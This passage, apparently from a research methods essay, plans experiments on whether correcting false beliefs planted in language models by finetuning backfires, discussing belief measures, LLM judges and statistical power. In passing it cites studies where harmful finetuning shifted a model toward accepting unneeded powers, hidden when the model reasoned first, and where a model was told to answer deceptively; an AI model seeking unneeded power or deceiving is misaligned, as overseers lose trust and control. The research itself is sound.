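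A model that ignores a doubtful correction would keep its old belief, which is residual influence. For a rebound, it would have to learn the opposite of what it reads, like the participant who took an official denial as a sign that the sports arena was to blame. It would have reason to do that if the source's denials usually turned out to be false, but not if the source were right half the time, so the experiment should include both kinds of unreliable source. *Vaccination against misinformation* found that, in people, retractions from trustworthy sources worked no better than those from experts, contrary to most earlier studies.

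A long or demanding prompt would stand in for mental load. The experimenters could ask for the kiln program in the middle of a long specification with dozens of other requirements. They could instead bury the corrections in long training documents, to imitate people who are distracted while reading a correction. This is probably the weakest of the three analogies, because a person who is memorising digits has less attention left for anything else, but a model performs the same calculations for each token whether or not the task is hard. A long prompt may make a model perform worse simply because the relevant words are further away or because there is more to get wrong. The experimenters could detect this by checking whether the never-misled models also make more mistakes.

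Repeating the test with long prompts in all seven conditions would take little work, because it requires no new training. Testing the effect of later training would need only an extra stage. Testing doubtful sources would take the most work, because every model, including the controls, would have to learn each source's record before the correction.

### What published studies compared

The next table shows which of the seven conditions each of four earlier studies included. For the Enron emails, "misled" means that the model had been given the emails, which were not false.

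| Condition | Tian and Rizoiu (capitals) | Slocum and colleagues | Chen and colleagues (Enron emails) | Prike and colleagues (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never misled, uncorrected | Yes | Untrained model only | Yes | Yes |
| Never misled, corrected | With the truth only | No | No | Yes |
| Misled, stopped | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misled, corrected | No | No | By unlearning | Yes |
| Misled, neutral | Yes | No | No | Yes |
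| Misled, mention | No | No | No | No |
| Misled, truth only | Yes | No | No | No |

Prike and colleagues included all four basic groups. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the standard experiment as having only three, with no group that reads only the correction.

Experiments with prompts have made other useful comparisons, but without changing the model's parameters. *Knowledge After Collapse* compared false answers that models had adopted under pressure in a conversation with mistakes they made without pressure. It also gave models both true and false corrections. True corrections without evidence succeeded in 108 of 115 cases after a model had adopted a false answer, but the results did not establish that models could reliably tell true corrections from false ones. The seven conditions include no errors that a model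 picked up by itself, which is another reason to repeat the experiment with real misconceptions.

None of these studies had all seven conditions. Tian and Rizoiu came closest, with five if we count the never-misled models that they corrected with only the truth. After planting the false capital, they used no text that named it, whether to deny it or just to mention it. Their results therefore can't show whether repeating a falsehood while correcting it does any harm, as the familiarity explanation of backfire claims.

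Filling this gap would take nine more training runs, three for each of the three sets of capitals. Researchers could continue training each misled model in two separate runs, one with full corrections and one with mentions, and each never-misled model in one run with full corrections. Each run would use about 2.1 million tokens, a tiny amount by the standards of language model training.

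## Which measurements and statistics would separate a rebound from noise?

After training models under the seven conditions, the experimenters would have to choose a measure of the belief, since a poor one can miss a rebound. They would also have to decide how large a difference between conditions must be to count as a rebound, since noise can produce differences too.

### Six ways to measure a belief

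| Measure | How it would work for the glaze | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | Ask for the firing temperature many times | Influence on tasks that the removal training didn't cover |
| Probability margin | Compare the probabilities of "1,180°C" and "1,060°C" | The same claim in other words |
| Downstream tasks | Ask for a kiln program | Influence on tasks that nobody thought to include |
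| Free text | Ask for an article about the glaze and score each claim | Beliefs that the article has no reason to mention |
| Probe | Train a classifier on the activations | Whether the model uses what the probe detects |
| Speed of relearning | Teach the false temperature again and count the training steps | Whether the model believes the claim now |

The margin is more sensitive than the direct answer because it can shrink a lot before the answer changes, as it did for the false capitals. But it compares only two exact answers. In three families of models, Tian and Rizoiu found some models that wrote the false capital even though the true one scored higher, and none that did the reverse, so a margin in favour of the truth doesn't guarantee that a model will write the true answer.

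In downstream tasks, reasoning before answering can hide the effects of finetuning. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, finetuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers, and tested whether the model would turn down resources and powers it didn't need. When three quarters of the training answers were harmful, the model did about as well as one trained only on correct advice, provided it reasoned first. With its reasoning switched off, it gave the right answer 30 percentage points less often. The study measured a tendency rather than a factual belief, but reasoning might hide a false belief about firing temperature in the same way, so the kiln test should run with reasoning both on and off.

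Free text has to be scored claim by claim, because an article can mention both temperatures, and a search for "1,180" would also count a sentence denying it. Scores also depend on how ambiguous answers are handled. Slocum and colleagues excluded them. When asked about events after its training data ended, the original model declined to answer about 50% of the time and the finetuned model 20%, so their scores cover different shares of the answers.

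Leaving vague answers out of the total could create a false rebound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after neutral training 30 of 100 articles give the false temperature and 70 give the true one. After correction, 20 give the false one, 20 give the true one, and 60 are vague. Fewer articles now give the false temperature, but their share of the clear articles has risen from 30% to 50%. Reporting false answers as a share of all answers is safer.

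### What a probe can show

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, probing can show that a model encodes some information, but not that the model uses it.

In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues compared the features a truth probe relies on with those that affect the model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, applied the probe, and split the activations into 16,384 features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. They ranked the features by how much weight the probe gave them, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing equally large sets that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing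 random sets changed 1%. The probe-only features did strongly affect the probe's own reading. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), removing the parts of a model that fed only the probe likewise moved the probe's score without changing the model's top prediction for the next token.

A model may use a concept without believing the claim. A model that has learned "1,060°C, not 1,180°C" has to represent 1,180°C to reject it. A probe might therefore find that number more easily after the correction than before, and removing it from the activations might make the kiln programs worse. Neither result would show that the model believes 1,180°C is the right temperature. To show that, the experimenters would have to strengthen or weaken what the probe detects and see whether the programs move towards the false temperature or away from it.

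### How quickly a belief comes back

In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) looked for traces of forgotten facts by measuring how fast a model relearned them. The facts were invented, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". One version of Qwen2.5-1.5B learned this fact, a second saw both names equally often but never together, and a third learned a wrong element for Myrorak. Zhou then trained all three on about 3,000 other new facts, which made the first version forget much of what it had learned, and finally taught all three the original fact.

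The first version needed about 0.7 fewer training updates than the second, which is roughly 18% of the updates needed to teach a new fact. The third version had no detectable advantage over the second, so practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element doesn't seem to explain the difference.

The same comparison would be useful for Oskel blue, with two cautions. First, relearning speed depends on the training method. Yoon and colleagues found that forgotten facts came back faster when they updated a small set of added parameters than when they updated the whole model. Second, a model that relearns the claim quickly may not currently believe it, just as someone who has forgotten their French may relearn it quickly without being able to speak it today.

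### Scoring by people and by other models

An experiment of this size produces tens of thousands of answers, so another language model would probably score most of them. Suppose this judge spots a false claim with probability q₁ and correctly clears an innocent answer with probability q₀. If the true share of false answers is θ, the judge will on average report

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse this to recover the true share:

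θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

They estimate q₀ and q₁ from a sample of answers that people have also labelled, and include the uncertainty of those estimates in the final error bars.

If the judge has the same error rates in every condition, it only shrinks the differences. Let q₁ be the share of false claims it labels correctly, and q₀ the share of other answers it labels correctly. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a true difference of ten points appears as six. Unequal error rates can create a difference where none exists. Corrected models will probably write "not 1,180°C" more often, and the judge may count that as a false claim. Suppose the true share of false claims is 20% in both conditions and q₁ is 0.9, but q₀ is 0.95 after neutral training and 0.85 after correction. The judge will report 22% and 30%, a false rebound of eight points. People should therefore label a sample from each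 condition without knowing which condition each answer came from.

People can do this very consistently when the question is simple. Tian and Rizoiu's two annotators agreed on 656 of 660 answers about capitals. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) compared a model judge with two people on 150 responses, and the judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) argues that checking whether a judge agrees with itself isn't enough. It compares two model judges with nine people whose ratings had an average correlation of 0.967. When people agree that closely, any large disagreement between them and a judge is probably due to an error by the judge.

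Recent studies give different estimates of how much the judge matters, but they measured different things. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed a safety test scored by three judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the result, and their disagreements about particular answers for another 17%. Kaplan attributes only 2 to 16% of the noise to the judge, but that estimate comes from having one judge score the same answers twice, which doesn't detect errors the judge makes consistently.

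Using the same judge for every condition cancels its constant biases, so Kaplan's lower figure is more relevant to a rebound. This assumes that the denials in corrected models' answers don't mislead the judge, which a second and third judge would help check. More test questions wouldn't help with this because they can't reduce the error from disagreement between judges, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out.

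### Repeating the question, the wording and the training

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one answer reveals little. Changing the wording adds more variation. Kaplan wrote each question in six ways and counted the six answers as one piece of evidence, because a model's answers to them tend to agree. Ignoring this agreement makes results look far too certain. Error bars that account for it can be more than three times as wide as the usual ones (*evalci*, 2026). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for these wider error bars and recommends comparing models question by question, so that differences in question difficulty cancel out.

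Training the model again is the most expensive kind of repetition, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several random seeds are rare for this reason. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers finetuned five copies of each model on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the score for harmful behaviour could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18 across five seeds on one standard language task, which is a standard deviation of about four percentage points.

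A good way to measure the noise in an experiment is to run the whole analysis where the true answer is zero. Kaplan did this by sampling 40 versions of the models twice and comparing each one with itself. For Oskel blue, the experimenters could split the neutrally trained models into two groups that differ only in their seeds. Any "rebound" in one group compared with the other would be noise.

### A false backfire of ten points

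Regression to the mean, which produced apparent backfires in people, can do the same in models. Suppose that a researcher plants 500 false facts, and that the model states each of them in 10% of its answers. The researcher samples 20 answers per fact. The chance that a particular fact never appears is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

so about 61 facts will score zero. The researcher wonders whether a correction could revive beliefs that seem to be gone, and corrects those 61 facts. Suppose the correction does nothing at all. At the retest, the facts will average 10%, because that was their true rate all along, and the researcher will report that the correction made the false beliefs ten points stronger.

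The researcher can prevent this by using one set of answers to choose the facts and a fresh set to measure the baseline, which would also average 10%. Another way is to choose facts by the same method for models that get neutral training. Those models will show the same ten-point rise.

### Forty chances of a false alarm

Since a rebound could turn up anywhere, it is tempting to measure everything. Suppose that the experimenters test 40 independent measures that the training didn't target, each at the usual 5% level, and that nothing has really changed. The chance of at least one false alarm is

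1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

At a 5% significance threshold, 40 comparisons of a model with itself will produce two false positives on average. Kaplan made 40 such comparisons, and exactly two showed a significant difference on the main test.

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence, as Swire-Thompson and colleagues did for their single apparent backfire, the claim about Marmite. They used the Holm–Bonferroni method, which compares the smallest of 40 p-values with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This limits false positives, but the experimenters would need about twice as many answers to detect the same effect at the strictest threshold.

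Preregistering one main outcome takes almost no effort. For Oskel blue, it could be the difference between corrected models and models given neutral training in the share of kiln programs that use the false temperature. The other measures can still be used to find possible effects, but those need testing on new data. Kaplan first tried seven traits, picked the two with the clearest changes and wrote new questions for them. On the new questions, a drop of about 18 points shrank to 12.

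### How many models a five-point rise needs

Suppose that the false temperature appears in 20% of programs after neutral training, and that correction raises this to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% level, each condition needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

independent answers. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

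A hundred answers from one trained model aren't independent, because they share whatever quirks that model picked up from its seed. If m is the number of answers per model and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same model, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 100 and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 5.95. Each condition then needs about 6,500 answers from 65 separately trained models. Collecting more answers from each model hardly helps, since even with 1,000 answers per model, each condition would still need 56 models.

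At these rates, even a correlation of 0.05 means the models' true rates have a standard deviation of about nine points. That is plausible but a little pessimistic, since Tian and Rizoiu's smallest Qwen model chose the false capital on 21.3% of boards, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points across five seeds.

The experiment proposed earlier, with one fact per model, would have 21 models in each condition. On these assumptions, it would have only about a 36% chance of detecting the five-point rise and about a 77% chance of detecting the invented rebound from 38% to 48%. Comparing each corrected model with the neutral model that started from the same saved copy would improve these chances. If half of the variation between models came from the first stage of training, this pairing would raise the 77% to about 94%.

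### Evidence that there was no rebound

A nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a rebound, because a test on those 21 models could easily miss a small one. An equivalence test can show that any effect is too small to matter. The experimenters first choose a margin, such as five points. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between correction and neutral training, and accept equivalence if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% because the test checks each side separately at the 5% level. Only the upper limit matters for ruling out a rebound, because a correction that lowers the false share by 30 points is welcome.

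Suppose two experiments both find a rise of one point. The first has a confidence interval of −2 to +4, which rules out a rebound of five points or more. The second has an interval of −6 to +8, which is consistent with both a five-point rebound and no rebound, so it is inconclusive.

Zhou had planned to call two models equivalent if the distance between their answer probabilities was below a margin of 0.03. But models with the same training history and different seeds were about 0.04 apart, so even they would have failed. Averaging over more models won't bring this distance down to zero, because a distance can't be negative, whereas a difference in the share of false answers can be positive or negative and does average out. For both measures, it makes sense to measure the variation between seeds before setting the margin, and to set the margin before looking at the corrected models.

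### Seeds and facts as random effects

The experiment has repetition at several levels: answers within wordings, wordings within models, and models that share a fact. A mixed-effects model, which is a statistical model and not a language model, handles all of them together. If p is the probability of a false answer, it could take the form

log[p / (1 − p)] = condition + fact + fact × condition + trained model + wording.

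The "condition" term is the average effect of correction or neutral training, which is what the experimenters want to know. The other terms are random effects, which means the analysis treats the facts, seeds and wordings tested as a sample from many possible ones. The "fact × condition" term allows a correction to work better on the glaze than on an invented tax law. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes such models as a generalisation of the wider error bars for overlapping questions.

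Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend this approach for evaluating AI systems. A summary from their employer, the US standards agency NIST (*New Report*), distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its expected performance on the larger population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in the first sense but not the second. Likewise, a rebound for seven invented facts would be a finding about only those seven, unless the analysis allows for variation between facts. With only seven, the estimate of that variation will be rough, so the wider conclusion needs more facts, not just more seeds.

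The formula works with odds, which can change the conclusion. If a correction multiplies the odds of a false answer by 1.5, the rate of false answers rises from 38% to 48% in the misled models, but only from 5% to about 7% in the never-misled ones. The effect is much larger for the misled models in percentage points, but identical in odds. The experimenters should choose a scale beforehand. Percentage points are closer to what a customer with a faulty kiln would care about.

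### A decision rule

The rule uses two differences in the share of kiln programs with the false temperature. The rebound difference is the share for misled models that were corrected minus the share for misled models given neutral training. The residual difference is the share for corrected models that had been misled minus the share for corrected models that had not. For each difference, the experimenters calculate a 95% interval from the mixed-effects model and convert it to percentage points. Using a 95% interval is slightly stricter than the equivalence test requires. If the whole interval is above zero, the effect is present. If it isn't, but its upper limit is below five points, the experiment has ruled out an effect large enough to matter. Otherwise the question is undecided. The next table applies the rule to invented results.

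| Rebound difference | Residual difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| +10 (+3 to +17) | +42 (+35 to +49) | Rebound |
| −16 (−23 to −9) | +16 (+9 to +23) | Residual influence, no rebound |
| +3 (−4 to +10) | +35 (+28 to +42) | Residual influence, rebound undecided |
| −32 (−37 to −27) | 0 (−4 to +4) | Neither |
| −15 (−38 to +8) | +17 (−6 to +40) | Both undecided |

Researchers should train more models before calling the third row a rebound. The correction has plainly failed there, and the false temperature is slightly more common than after neutral training, so this is the row people would be most tempted to write up as one.

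The verdicts hold only if the never-misled models can still write working kiln programs after the correction, and if people have checked the judge in each condition. Other wrong temperatures don't count towards either difference and should be reported separately as general damage. A rise that appears only in a probe or in the speed of relearning doesn't count as a rebound in the belief, but it would justify trying more downstream tasks. Even after a verdict of "rebound", the experimenters should repeat the result with new seeds and new facts before advising any developer to stop using a correction.
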